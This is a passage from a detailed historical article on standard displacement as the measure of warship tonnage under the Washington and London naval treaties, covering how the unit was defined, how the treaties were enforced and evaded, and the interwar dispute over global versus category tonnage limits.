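# Standard displacement as the tonnage unit of the Washington and London naval treaties

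## How warships were weighed and what the naval treaties limited

Standard displacement is the weight of a warship with its crew, weapons and wartime supplies aboard, but without fuel or reserve feedwater (spare fresh water for its boilers). The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy adopted it in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of individual ships and the total size of fleets. Later treaties used the same unit until the system broke down in the late 1930s. Each government calculated the figure for its own ships and reported it to the others. Japan, Italy and Germany cheated extensively. *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, describes the advantage as roughly that of building a "10,000 ton ship" on 12,000 tons. Whether such a ship broke a treaty depends on its true weight and the limits that applied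 to its owner at the time.

### Displacement

A floating ship pushes aside a quantity of water that weighs exactly as much as the ship does. This is Archimedes' principle, and it makes it possible to weigh a ship without a scale: find the volume of the hull below the waterline, then work out what that much water weighs. (The gross and net "tonnage" of merchant ships is a different thing, a measure of internal volume.)

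Seawater weighs about 64 pounds per cubic foot, so 35 cubic feet of it make one long ton of 2,240 pounds, the ton of the naval treaties. That gives the formula

displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

with the dimensions in feet. Length here means length at the waterline, beam is the ship's width, and draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline. The first three multiplied together give a box. The block coefficient is the share of that box which the underwater hull really fills: nearly all of it for a barge, somewhere around half for a fast cruiser with a narrow bow and stern.

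A restricted US Navy data sheet in the digital collections of East Carolina University describes a cruiser with eight 8-inch guns, 589 feet 5 inches long at the waterline and 67 feet 7 inches wide, with a maximum draught of 23 feet. A box with these dimensions would hold about 916,000 cubic feet, or 26,200 tons of seawater. If the hull fills half the box, the loaded ship weighs 13,100 tons. If a slightly fuller hull fills 55 per cent, the ship weighs 14,400 tons, a difference of 1,300 tons.

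The sheet lists the same ship at 10,000 tons standard, with 1,450 tons of fuel oil. The oil adds about a seventh to the rated weight. Sinking a hull of this length and beam by one inch takes at most 95 tons, so the ship sits at least 15 inches deeper with full tanks than with empty ones. It rises again as it uses up oil, ammunition and food. Because a warship's weight varies this much, a limit in tons has to specify what is on board. Before 1922 navies had several conventions for this. One of them, "normal displacement", included two-thirds of the stores and ammunition. "Full-load displacement" includes full supplies of everything, including fuel.

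A navy can still weigh its own ships without much difficulty. The crew reads the draught marks on both sides of the hull at the bow, amidships and the stern, and takes the average. Tables made for that hull then give the volume of water displaced at that draught. On merchant ships the method is accurate to about half a per cent, which would be 50 tons on a 10,000-ton cruiser and 175 on a 35,000-ton battleship. A foreign navy doesn't have the tables and doesn't know how much oil is in the tanks.

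### Why a ceiling forces a trade

Designers also calculate displacement by adding up the weights of a ship's parts. They usually group these into hull structure, armour, machinery (boilers, turbines and shafts), armament (guns, turrets and ammunition), equipment and stores, and fuel. Early estimates are uncertain, so designers often add a margin. The treaty figure excludes fuel, and the other weights together must fit within a fixed limit.

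Steel plate weighs about 40 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness, so a belt of side armour 400 feet long and 15 feet deep, on both sides of the ship, weighs about 220 tons per inch of thickness. A faster ship needs more machinery, because the power required rises roughly with the cube of speed. Going from 32 knots to 34 takes about a fifth more power, and the extra boilers and turbines need a longer hull.

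The US Navy's General Board, the panel of senior officers that set requirements for new ships, wanted a cruiser within the 1922 limit of 10,000 tons. Shipscribe's *Photo #: S-584-190* describes "Sketch A", a preliminary plan of 16 November 1923 that met the Board's requirements with twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots on a 620-foot hull. The designers gave up all armour except light plating on the conning tower, the protected command post, but the design still proved too heavy and too costly. About January 1925 the Bureau of Construction and Repair, the navy's design office, drew "Design # 10" to show the Board how size and cost could be reduced. According to Shipscribe's *Photo #: S-584-206*, it had nine guns instead of twelve.

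### The treaties, 1922 to 1939

The First World War left the victors with more warships than they needed, and in the United States Congress and public opinion pressed for savings. The President called a conference at Washington, and the five powers signed its treaty on 6 February 1922. It came into force on 17 August 1923. The text, which is available in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed no capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) above 35,000 tons or with guns above 16 inches. Aircraft carriers could go to 27,000 tons, and each state could have two of up to 33,000. No other fighting ship could exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches. The treaty also gave each navy a total for its capital ships and another for its carriers:

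| State | Capital ships (replacement total, tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, an annotated edition of the naval articles of the Treaty of Versailles, gives the ratio of these totals as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The 1.75 for France and Italy is approximate, since their share is 1.67 in the capital-ship totals and 2.2 in the carrier totals. Japan's ratio of three to five, which mattered most politically, is exact in both.

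Some ships legally exceeded the limit. Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood*, which the treaty lists at 41,200 tons, and any power could add up to 3,000 tons to an old capital ship for protection against submarines and aircraft. For new capital ships and carriers, each government had to send the others the standard displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught at the start of construction and again on completion. Anyone could then calculate the block coefficient, the only other term in the displacement formula, but the treaty gave no one the right to board the ships and check the figures.

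The Washington Treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so a state could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could pay for. President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit these ships. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratios to the smaller classes, with about 250,000 tons of cruisers for themselves. The British wanted 70 cruisers to protect their trade, most of them smaller ships with 6-inch guns. Even at 7,500 tons each, these would total 525,000 tons. Japan wanted 70 per cent of its likely enemy's strength, up from the 60 per cent set at Washington. The conference ended without an agreement.

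The naval powers reached agreement in London three years later, when the Depression was squeezing every budget. The treaty of 22 April 1930, as printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, kept the Washington definition of standard displacement for surface ships and stopped the building of replacement capital ships until the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still use some earlier allowances. Part III set separate totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. For them the treaty came into force on 27 October 1930. The other parts would have bound France and Italy once they ratified. According to the State Department's notes, neither became a party, so both remained under the Washington limits alone.

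Japan ended the system by giving notice to terminate the Washington Treaty. The State Department received the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on its first possible date. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted the ratio system discontinued. Under Article XXIII, notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, in this case after 31 December 1936, when the limits of the 1930 treaty also expired. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull called the notice a source of regret but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty".

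Germany was under different rules. The Treaty of Versailles limited it to six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and forbade it submarines. A replacement armoured ship could displace 10,000 tons and a light cruiser 6,000. These clauses date from 1919, before standard displacement existed, and do not specify what a ship should have on board when weighed. Britain, for its part, set them aside in an exchange of notes with Germany on 18 June 1935. NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) limits the German fleet to 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's tonnage, in principle category by category, and allows submarines up to 45 per cent, with a right to claim more after notice and discussion. Naval Gazing describes the agreement as also holding Germany to the Washington and London rules, but the notes set no maximum for a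 single ship and record only that Germany favoured a system with such maximums.

The last general treaty, signed in London on 25 March 1936 by the United States, Britain and its dominions, and France, dropped national totals but kept limits on individual ships. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists maximums of 35,000 tons for a capital ship, 23,000 for a carrier and 2,000 for a submarine, and a ban until 1943 on new cruisers above 8,000 tons or with guns above 6.1 inches. Governments had to announce each ship at least four months before laying its keel. Britain had pushed for a 14-inch limit on battleship guns because its designers doubted that 35,000 tons was enough for a balanced ship with 16-inch guns and the speed they now needed. That limit was to lapse if any Washington power stayed out of the treaty, and it lapsed because Japan did not join.

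An escalator clause, Article 25, let the parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so first. By 1938 the American, British and French naval authorities had concluded that Japan was building capital ships above 35,000 tons. The United States invoked the clause on 31 March, citing Japan's refusal to give any information about its shipbuilding, and on 30 June the three governments raised the ceiling to 45,000 tons. Italy joined the treaty and accepted the new ceiling on 2 December; UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) confirms the date. That day Britain told Italy that it did not intend to exceed 40,000 tons unless another European country did, Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Agreement* (1938) reported.

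Germany had accepted the 1936 rules, with reservations, in a separate agreement with Britain that took effect on 4 November 1937. It withdrew on 28 April 1939, but the sources differ on how much it renounced. The State Department's notes on Versailles refer to the whole arrangement, while the German text in WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* refers to the 1935 ratio and Part III of the 1937 agreement, on the exchange of information. The 1936 treaty was to run until the end of 1942, but a party at war could suspend it, and little of it remained to enforce after war broke out in 1939.

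### Which limits bound which state

| State | Period | Agreement | Limit on a single ship | Limit on the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, British Commonwealth | 17 Aug 1923 – 31 Dec 1936 | Washington | 35,000 tons (capital ship), 10,000 (cruiser) | Capital ships, carriers |
| | 27 Oct 1930 – 31 Dec 1936 | London 1930, in addition | 2,000 tons (submarine), with a few exceptions | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines |
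| | 1 Jan – 28 July 1937 | None in force | None | None |
| | From 29 July 1937 | London 1936 (without South Africa and Ireland) | 35,000 tons, then 45,000 from 30 June 1938; 8,000 (cruiser) | None |
| Japan | 17 Aug 1923 – 31 Dec 1936 | Washington; also London 1930 from 27 Oct 1930 | As for the United States | As for the United States, with lower totals |
| | From 1 Jan 1937 | None | None | None |
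| France | 17 Aug 1923 – 31 Dec 1936 | Washington only | 35,000 tons; 10,000 (cruiser) | Capital ships, carriers |
| | 1 Jan – 28 July 1937 | None in force | None | None |
| | From 29 July 1937 | London 1936 | As for the United States | None |
| Italy | 17 Aug 1923 – 31 Dec 1936 | Washington only | 35,000 tons; 10,000 (cruiser) | Capital ships, carriers |
| | 1 Jan 1937 – 1 Dec 1938 | None | None | None |
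| | From 2 Dec 1938 | London 1936, as amended | 45,000 tons; 8,000 (cruiser) | None |
| Germany | 10 Jan 1920 – 18 June 1935 | Versailles | 10,000 tons (armoured ship), 6,000 (light cruiser) | Numbers of ships; no submarines |
| | 18 June 1935 – 28 Apr 1939 | Anglo-German notes | None in the notes | 35 per cent of Commonwealth tonnage; submarines 45 per cent |
| | From 4 Nov 1937 | Anglo-German agreement of 1937 | As in London 1936, with reservations; 45,000 tons from 30 June 1938 | None beyond the 1935 ratio |

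The periods without limits matter as much as the limits in judging whether a ship broke a treaty. For almost seven months in 1937 no general treaty limited any country's ships, because the old treaties had expired and the new one had not yet been ratified. The signatories had promised only to exchange basic particulars of new ships in the meantime, and that promise expired on 1 July. Italy had no limit for 23 months. A Japanese battleship begun after 1936 could be twice the size of an American one without breaking any agreement, but a Japanese cruiser completed at 11,000 tons in 1932 was a clear breach.

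Ships begun under one set of rules and finished under another are harder to judge. The 1936 treaty let any vessel laid down before the treaty came into force keep its old classification, however heavy it was. This settled the ship's status under the new treaty, but it did not excuse a ship that had exceeded the Washington Treaty's limit while that treaty was still in force.

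## What standard displacement counted, what it left out, and why

The Washington Treaty defines standard displacement in a single sentence in Chapter II, Part 4. That sentence specifies what a warship has on board when its government calculates its displacement, so each phrase affects how much of a 10,000-ton or 35,000-ton limit a designer could use for guns and armour.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

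In the text at ibiblio, the ship must be "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". "Complete" rules out weighing a ship that still lacks a turret, and "fully manned" puts the whole crew aboard. "Engined" covers the boilers, turbines and shafts. On a natural reading it also covers the water in the boilers, because the only feedwater the definition excludes is the reserve.

The definition then lists what the ship must carry. "All armament and ammunition" was stricter than the older normal displacement, which counted two-thirds of the ammunition. "Provisions and fresh water for crew" included the crew's drinking water but not reserve water for the boilers. The list ends with stores and implements "of every description that are intended to be carried in war", such as boats, tools and spare parts, though only the navy that owned a ship knew what it intended to carry.

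The definition's last phrase, "without fuel or reserve feed water on board", excludes the weight of both. Read literally, the definition includes lubricating oil, since the treaty doesn't exclude it. It also doesn't mention water carried as ballast or in side compartments for torpedo protection, a gap the British used in the battleship *Nelson*.

A ship at standard displacement has a full crew and full magazines but no fuel or reserve feedwater. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) notes that no ship was ever really in this condition. A navy therefore can't read standard displacement from the draught marks. It has to weigh the ship as it floats, subtract the fuel and reserve feedwater in the tanks, and add any missing shells or stores. The figures for these corrections come from the ship's records.

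### The argument over fuel

According to Naval Gazing, the most obvious measure would have included a fixed share (all, two-thirds or half) of a ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much longer range than other navies' ships. If fuel had counted, an American ship would have had to give up guns or armour to carry extra fuel that an Italian ship of the same treaty tonnage, built for short trips in the Mediterranean, did not need.

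Article XIX of the treaty made the American problem worse. To get Japan to accept the lower ratio, the other powers agreed to ban new bases and fortifications in much of the western Pacific, so the United States could not build new bases in the Philippines or Guam, or enlarge its repair facilities there. Hawaii was exempt, but it is more than 4,500 nautical miles from Manila. A fleet that sailed from Hawaii to fight in the western Pacific would need fuel for the crossing and the fighting, and possibly for the voyage home.

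American officers also had fewer tons to work with than they had wanted. According to a history lecture hosted by Kansas State University, the American proposal would have stopped construction at about half the fleet levels that the navy's General Board had first recommended. The Board protested without success.

The delegates left out fuel and reserve feedwater and counted everything else in full. They probably reached this compromise around New Year 1922. A cable from Washington dated 4 January, printed in the New Zealand Evening Post article *Technical Problems* (1922), reported that the naval experts had "agreed upon a standard ton for the replacement programme". The phrase could refer to the new loading condition, or only to the choice of the 2,240-pound ton over the metric one. The experts had finished by 6 February, when the powers signed the treaty.

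The evidence for the bargaining itself is thin. Naval Gazing cites no minutes and does not name the delegations that favoured counting fuel or describe what Britain, Japan, France or Italy wanted. The U.S. Naval War College (1921) published minutes of 21 meetings of the Committee on Limitation of Armament, and a separate 747-page volume, Conference on the Limitation of Armament (1922), covers the subcommittees. Any firm account of who proposed what would have to rest on these official records.

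Geography gives some idea of each country's interest. Britain had to protect sea routes around the world, but it had bases along most of them, so its ships could refuel more often than American ships. Japan expected to fight in the western Pacific, close to home. A rule that counted fuel would have favoured Japan over the United States, much as a better tonnage ratio would have, and the two countries had just spent weeks arguing over that ratio. This doesn't show that Japan asked for such a rule.

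### Two cruisers of 10,000 tons

An example with round numbers shows how much was at stake. Suppose two navies each build a cruiser of 10,000 tons, and both ships burn a ton of oil for every five nautical miles at cruising speed. The Mediterranean cruiser needs a range of 5,000 miles, so it carries 1,000 tons of oil. The Pacific cruiser needs 10,000 miles and carries 2,000 tons. In both ships the hull, machinery, crew and stores weigh 7,500 tons. To keep the sum simple, ignore reserve feedwater. If the treaty counts a share *s* of the fuel, then

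weight left for guns, ammunition and armour = 10,000 − 7,500 − *s* × fuel

| Share of fuel counted | Mediterranean cruiser (tons) | Pacific cruiser (tons) | Difference (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Two-thirds | 1,833 | 1,167 | 667 |
| Half | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| None (the rule adopted) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

If all the fuel counts, the Mediterranean ship has three times as much weight for fighting equipment as the Pacific ship. At 220 tons per inch of side armour, the 1,000-ton difference is enough for a belt four and a half inches thicker. Counting fuel and raising the cruiser limit to 11,500 tons would not have removed the American disadvantage, because both ships would have gained 1,500 tons and the difference would still have been 1,000. The difference depends only on the share of fuel that counts and the extra fuel that the Pacific ship needs.

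The adopted rule does not make the ships quite equal. With full tanks, the Pacific cruiser weighs 12,000 tons and the Mediterranean one 11,000. For ships of similar shape, the power needed at a given speed rises roughly with the two-thirds power of displacement, so the Pacific ship needs about 6 per cent more power to keep up. If the machinery weighs 2,000 tons, that adds about 120 tons, and the larger tanks add more weight. Naval Gazing, without the arithmetic, similarly concludes that the American ship would still be weaker than the Italian one but that the fight would be much more even.

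Under this rule, both ships also weigh well over 10,000 tons at sea without breaking the treaty. A navy could add range to a design with almost no increase in its treaty tonnage, so the limit did little to restrict fuel capacity.

### Old ships kept their old weights

The definition applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Ships already complete kept their existing ratings under their own country's system of measurement. The treaty's lists of the ships each power could keep therefore mix several national conventions, some of which counted part of the fuel.

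The treaty then added old and new tons together. Britain could keep ships totalling 580,450 tons. When it finished two new battleships, it had to scrap four old ones rated at 91,500 tons in total, and the treaty gives the resulting total as 558,950. That equals 580,450 minus 91,500 plus 70,000 for the new ships, so the treaty subtracted tons on the British system and added tons of standard displacement as if they were the same unit.

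The American total has a similar problem. It includes 65,200 tons for two unfinished ships of the West Virginia class, or 32,600 each, the rating of their finished sister *Maryland* under the old American system. Because these two ships would be completed after the treaty, the rules required rating them by standard displacement.

The treaty counted tonnage in long tons, so the figures for French and Italian ships, which were listed in metric tons, had to be converted. A metric ton is 1.6 per cent lighter than a long ton, so France's ten ships, at 221,170 metric tons, counted as about 217,700. It is less clear which unit Japan's list used. UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives Japan's ships in plain tons, while ibiblio's copy labels the same figures as metric. If they were metric, Japan's fleet would be about 4,700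 tons smaller. The British print is probably right, since ibiblio's copy has at least one other error. Its figures for the French ships don't add up to the total it gives, while the British figures do.

Both systems stayed in use for years. In March 1929 Sir Cyril Cobb, a British MP, asked whether the Admiralty would re-rate its pre-war ships, since the new method would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of every country's old ships. Hansard (1929), the official record of parliamentary debates, records that the government answered by quoting the treaty clause on old ships. The Navy List, the official register of British warships, gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty.

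### Quantities the treaty never fixed

The treaty said that ammunition, provisions and crew counted, but not how many shells, how many weeks of food or how many pounds per man. On 29 January 1931 Commander Bellairs, another member of parliament, asked the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy) how Britain worked these out and whether other countries did the same. Hansard (1931) records the answers:

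- **Crew.** Britain counted a war crew, at 320 pounds for each man and his belongings. The Admiralty had no reason to think that others used a different basis for the size of the crew, but it did not know what weight per man they used.
- **Provisions and fresh water.** Britain allowed enough for the period that experience had shown to be sufficient, which varied slightly between types of ship. The Admiralty did not know the period used by others.
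- **Ammunition.** Britain counted its usual number of rounds for each calibre of gun and designed the magazines to hold that number. The Admiralty did not know whether other navies used the same number, or the same weight per round.
- **Miscellaneous stores.** The Admiralty had no reason to think that any country left out part of its war equipment.

The treaty did not require its signatories to explain how they calculated standard displacement. By then it had been in force for more than seven years, and one of the main signatories still did not know how the others calculated the figure.

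Bellairs had asked whether magazines must be "full to capacity". The Admiralty answered in terms of a standard number of rounds. For British ships this made no difference, since the magazines held exactly that number. But a navy could build larger magazines, count only a standard load, and fill the rest in wartime. The treaty's wording about what a navy intended to carry in war would forbid this, but another government would have trouble proving the intention.

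Honest differences of this kind were probably small. A crew of 700 weighs 100 tons at 320 pounds a man and 75 tons at 240. An 8-inch shell with its propellant also weighs about 320 pounds, so counting 100 rounds per gun instead of 150 takes about 57 tons off the figure for a cruiser with eight guns. If each man eats five pounds of food a day, leaving out a month's provisions takes off another 47 tons. Together these choices come to about 130 tons, or 1.3 per cent of a 10,000-ton cruiser. They could explain a ship that came out at 10,100 tons on another navy's method, but not one that came out at 12,000.

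### What governments had to report

The only check was the exchange of weights and dimensions for new capital ships and carriers, including mean draught at standard displacement. Each government also had to tell the others "promptly" which old ship each new one would replace, and when the new ship was authorised, laid down and completed.

Under the Washington Treaty, a power did not have to report its own cruisers, only warships of any type that it built for countries outside the treaty. If a British yard built a cruiser for Chile, for example, Britain had to send its displacement and dimensions to Washington and Tokyo.

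The London treaty of 1930 closed most of this gap. Article 10, in the text at NavWeaps, covers cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and requires a report within one month after the keel is laid and another within one month after completion. It also adds the type of ship and the calibre of its largest gun to the details that must be reported. But France and Italy never became parties, so Italy built its heavy cruisers without any treaty duty to report their weight.

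These reports could expose a careless mistake but not a consistent lie. If the owner of the cruiser from the US Navy data sheet reports 10,000 tons and a mean draught of 17 feet 6 inches, the block coefficient comes out at 0.50, which is normal for a fast cruiser. But the ship might really weigh 11,000 tons. If its waterline area fills about 70 per cent of the rectangle of length and beam, each inch of draught corresponds to about 66 tons, so the true draught is about 15 inches more than reported. As long as the owner understates both weight and draught, the figures still agree.

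Other navies could check a ship's reported length and beam against photographs. The draught was harder to check, because a ship never floated at its standard draught. In a reply to a reader, Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could hide perhaps 30 per cent extra weight by reporting a false draught, and that anything more would become increasingly obvious, but it gives no calculation.

### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

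The United States openly used the treaty's wording to gain tonnage. Article IX let each power build its two 33,000-ton carriers by converting ships it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States chose the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* describes a design drawing dated 18 February 1922, less than two weeks after the Washington treaty was signed. It shows a ship 850 feet long at the waterline, with eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots. The drawing lists the ship's displacement as 38,830 tons in normal condition and 33,000 tons under the treaty's definition.

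Naval Gazing explains that the navy found it could not build effective carriers on 33,000 tons, and the ships came out at 36,000. The United States argued that it could add 3,000 tons to each under the clause that allowed extra protection against air and submarine attack. It listed both ships at 33,000 tons for most of their careers, with a note about the allowance. Fully loaded, *Lexington* displaced nearly 48,000 tons.

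The American reading has some support, but the case against it is stronger. In its favor, the clause names aircraft carriers as well as capital ships and lets a power add protection to "existing tonnage", and the two hulls were already under construction when the conference met. But the clause sets rules for reconstructing ships that a power "retained", and the treaty would have scrapped these two if the United States had not turned them into carriers. They were also years from completion, so there was no finished carrier to reconstruct. Article IX sets a maximum of 33,000 tons for exactly this kind of conversion, and the definitions require a ship completed after the treaty to be rated at its actual weight in the standard condition.

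The 6,000 tons affected how many more carriers the United States could build. At 33,000 tons each, the two ships used 66,000 tons of the country's 135,000-ton allowance, leaving 69,000. In 1927 the General Board recommended building one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years, which would use exactly that amount. If the navy had listed the two ships at 36,000 tons each, the remaining 63,000 tons would have been enough for only four of these carriers.

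Naval Gazing mentions no protest from the other signatories. They did disagree about the next sentence of the same clause, which banned changes to the mounting of an old battleship's main guns. The United States at first took this to forbid raising the guns' maximum elevation to increase their range, but later adopted Britain's view that it did not.

### Submarines, and the text of 1936

The 1930 treaty's 2,000-ton limit on submarines required a new definition of standard displacement, because the one for surface ships did not suit them. A submarine dives by letting water into its ballast tanks, so its weight depends on how much water they hold. Parts of its outer structure also flood freely, and it is not obvious whether that water should count toward its displacement.

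Article 6 therefore uses the submarine's surface displacement and leaves out water in the parts that are not watertight. It counts crew, weapons, ammunition, provisions and stores, as it does for other ships, but not fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water. A cruiser's standard displacement, by contrast, includes its crew's drinking water and, on a literal reading, its lubricating oil.

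The same article requires a rating in the standard condition for "each naval combatant vessel", with no exception for old ones. Taken literally, this put old cruisers and destroyers on the same scale as new ones. But the article also repeats the Washington rules for surface ships, which let old ships keep their national ratings, and the treaty does not specify which provision takes precedence.

The 1936 London treaty put both definitions in its first article. The surface-ship definition is the 1922 sentence with "vessel" in place of "ship", and the submarine definition is the 1930 wording. The drafters still set no number of shells, no period for provisions and no weight per man, five years after the Admiralty had admitted that it did not know what other navies used. The Allies repeated the surface-ship definition in the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, again without fixing these quantities.

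## One total or a limit for each type of ship

After agreeing on how to measure a ship's tonnage, governments still had to decide whether to limit each navy as a whole or each type of ship. France wanted global tonnage, a single total for each navy that its government could divide among battleships, cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. Britain wanted category tonnage, a separate total for each type. The Washington Treaty had set separate totals for capital ships and carriers, and from 1926 to 1930 the powers argued over whether to do the same for all other types. The choice also affected how much a state could gain by understating a ship's weight.

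### What each navy wanted

The French position goes back to the Washington conference. *Capital Ships*, a December 1921 cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that the French delegates accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused the same proportion for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines, which they regarded as defensive. Even for capital ships, France reserved the right to use its tonnage as it saw fit within the total, according to the treaty text at ibiblio.

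If a navy with less money than its rival has to divide its tonnage among ship types in the same proportions, it will be weaker in every type. With one total, called global tonnage, it can concentrate on a type the rival finds hard to counter. For France this was the submarine, which Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the naval talks between the wars, calls the country's most effective vessel. André Tardieu, the French prime minister, told the London conference in 1930 that limits by category suited the naval powers, while global tonnage was better for countries whose navies were less important to them.

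Italy voted with France on the method but cared more about parity with the French fleet. Its foreign minister, Dino Grandi, would not commit to either system until the powers had settled their ratios and total tonnages. Italy also valued submarines. Its delegation, quoted by the Comms Museum, called them the only weapon that gave weaker navies, which had no battleships, some chance against those ships.

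The British and Americans argued that categories made other fleets predictable. Hugh Gibson, an American delegate, said in London that under categories each nation knew exactly what the others were planning, while a global total left uncertainty that would lead to fear and then competitive building. For Britain the uncertainty was mainly about French submarines. Admiralty officials told Parliament in 1927 that any estimate of British needs had to take the growing number of these submarines into account.

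But neither country wanted categories everywhere. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, was willing to limit heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns but preferred to leave the 6-inch type unlimited, because Britain wanted many of them to protect trade. The US Navy's General Board wanted a single cruiser class, which would have let it put its whole allowance into 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. Japan supported categories but opposed fixing the size of ships within them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) reported that Japan also proposed in 1927 to leave out small submarines and carriers under 10,000 tons. Each of these navies wanted freedom in the types it meant to build, and France wanted it for its whole fleet.

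### One total spent two ways

Suppose a treaty gives a navy 200,000 tons for cruisers, destroyers and submarines together. It could build either of these fleets:

| Type | Tons per ship | Mixed fleet | Submarine fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruisers | 10,000 | 8 ships, 80,000 tons | 2 ships, 20,000 tons |
| Destroyers | 1,500 | 60 ships, 90,000 tons | 20 ships, 30,000 tons |
| Submarines | 1,000 | 30 boats, 30,000 tons | 150 boats, 150,000 tons |
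| Total | | 200,000 tons | 200,000 tons |

If a rival wants one 1,500-ton destroyer for each enemy submarine, it needs 45,000 tons of destroyers against the mixed fleet and 225,000 tons against the submarine fleet. The second figure is 1.5 times the whole destroyer allowance Britain accepted in 1930. Under a global tonnage limit, the rival would not know which fleet to prepare for until the other side started building.

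If the mixed fleet's figures were the category limits, the navy could not build the submarine fleet. A right to transfer ten per cent into a category would raise its submarine allowance from 30,000 tons to 33,000. The navy could then build three more submarines but would have to give up two destroyers.

### From the Preparatory Commission to London

The League of Nations set up its Preparatory Commission to draft a general disarmament treaty, leaving a later conference only to fill in the figures. At the first session, which opened in May 1926, Joseph Paul-Boncour of France proposed a single limit on each navy's total tonnage. By July the French and Italians had won over a majority of the naval subcommittee. Britain, the United States, Chile and Argentina filed a minority report. The *Journal de Genève* complained that the majority included Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which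 had almost none.

In the spring of 1927 Britain and France put forward rival drafts, one limiting each type of ship and the other limiting only total tonnage. According to the Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927), the Swedish delegate then suggested a compromise, with a total for every country, categories for the great powers only, and advance publication of all building programmes. Paul-Boncour promised a new proposal, and the French compromise that followed let a state divide its total among categories and later move tonnage between them. The commission could not agree on it either.

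France declined President Coolidge's invitation to the Geneva conference of 1927 because the agenda covered only navies and ignored its views on global tonnage. Italy also stayed away. The three powers that attended all accepted some form of category limit. Papers Past's *Three Proposals* lists the American categories as cruisers from 3,000 to 10,000 tons, destroyers from 600 to 3,000 tons with a speed above 17 knots, and an unlimited class of ships of negligible fighting value. The Americans were also prepared to split cruisers into two classes, but that did not settle how many tons each navy could have. Time's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the Americans could have accepted either the high British level or the low Japanese one, but Britain and Japan remained too far apart.

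Britain and France tried to settle the matter between themselves in 1928. Their diplomats in Washington sent the plan to the State Department in two nearly identical notes, *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State* and *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*. The plan limited capital ships, carriers over 10,000 tons, cruisers with guns above 6 inches, and submarines over 600 tons. For the cruisers and submarines, a conference would set one maximum for all countries, and each country would declare its own figure below that.

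The plan left all other types unlimited, so Britain could build any number of 6-inch cruisers and France any number of small submarines. According to a British committee record at HK Intexts, the small submarines were exempt "on the theory that they were defensive in character". The plan did limit the 8-inch cruiser, the type the Americans most wanted.

The United States refused the plan. In its reply, summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* (1928), it suggested letting a country exceed its limit for one class by an agreed percentage if it deducted the tons from other classes. This was close to the French compromise of 1927. In April 1929 Gibson told the Preparatory Commission that the United States still preferred a plain limit for each category but was inclined to accept the French method, as Papers Past's *Naval Tonnage* reported.

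France brought its "transactional" plan to the London conference in January 1930. According to Papers Past's *Limitation of Navies*, each power would declare its total tonnage and the tonnage for each of five categories. After giving notice, it could transfer an agreed share, perhaps ten per cent, from one category to another. One category combined destroyers and small cruisers, which suited France.

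The British accepted transfers only among less powerful ships. Time's *Conference Brutal Parallels* reported that Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, opposed them for capital ships, carriers and submarines. The *Manchester Guardian*, quoted in Papers Past, objected to the principle because transfers could keep upsetting any balance the conference reached.

Even if the powers had agreed on the method, they would still have been far apart on tonnage. In a memorandum of February 1930, France put its fleet at 681,808 tons and asked for 724,479 by 1936, according to The Spectator (1930). About 99,000 tons of this was for submarines, according to a breakdown in Papers Past. The United States, Britain and Japan settled on 52,700 tons of submarines each. A ten per cent transfer would have raised that to about 58,000, still far below the French figure.

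Britain did concede that very small navies could transfer tonnage freely between types of surface ship. The Evening Post's *Naval Tonnage* (1930) reported that Lord Cecil accepted this at the Preparatory Commission in December 1930 for any navy of up to 100,000 tons in total.

### What the London treaty adopted

Part III of the 1930 treaty divided cruisers by gun calibre and set the following limits on completed tonnage, to take effect on 31 December 1936 (text at NavWeaps). The last row is the sum of the rows above it.

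| Category | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
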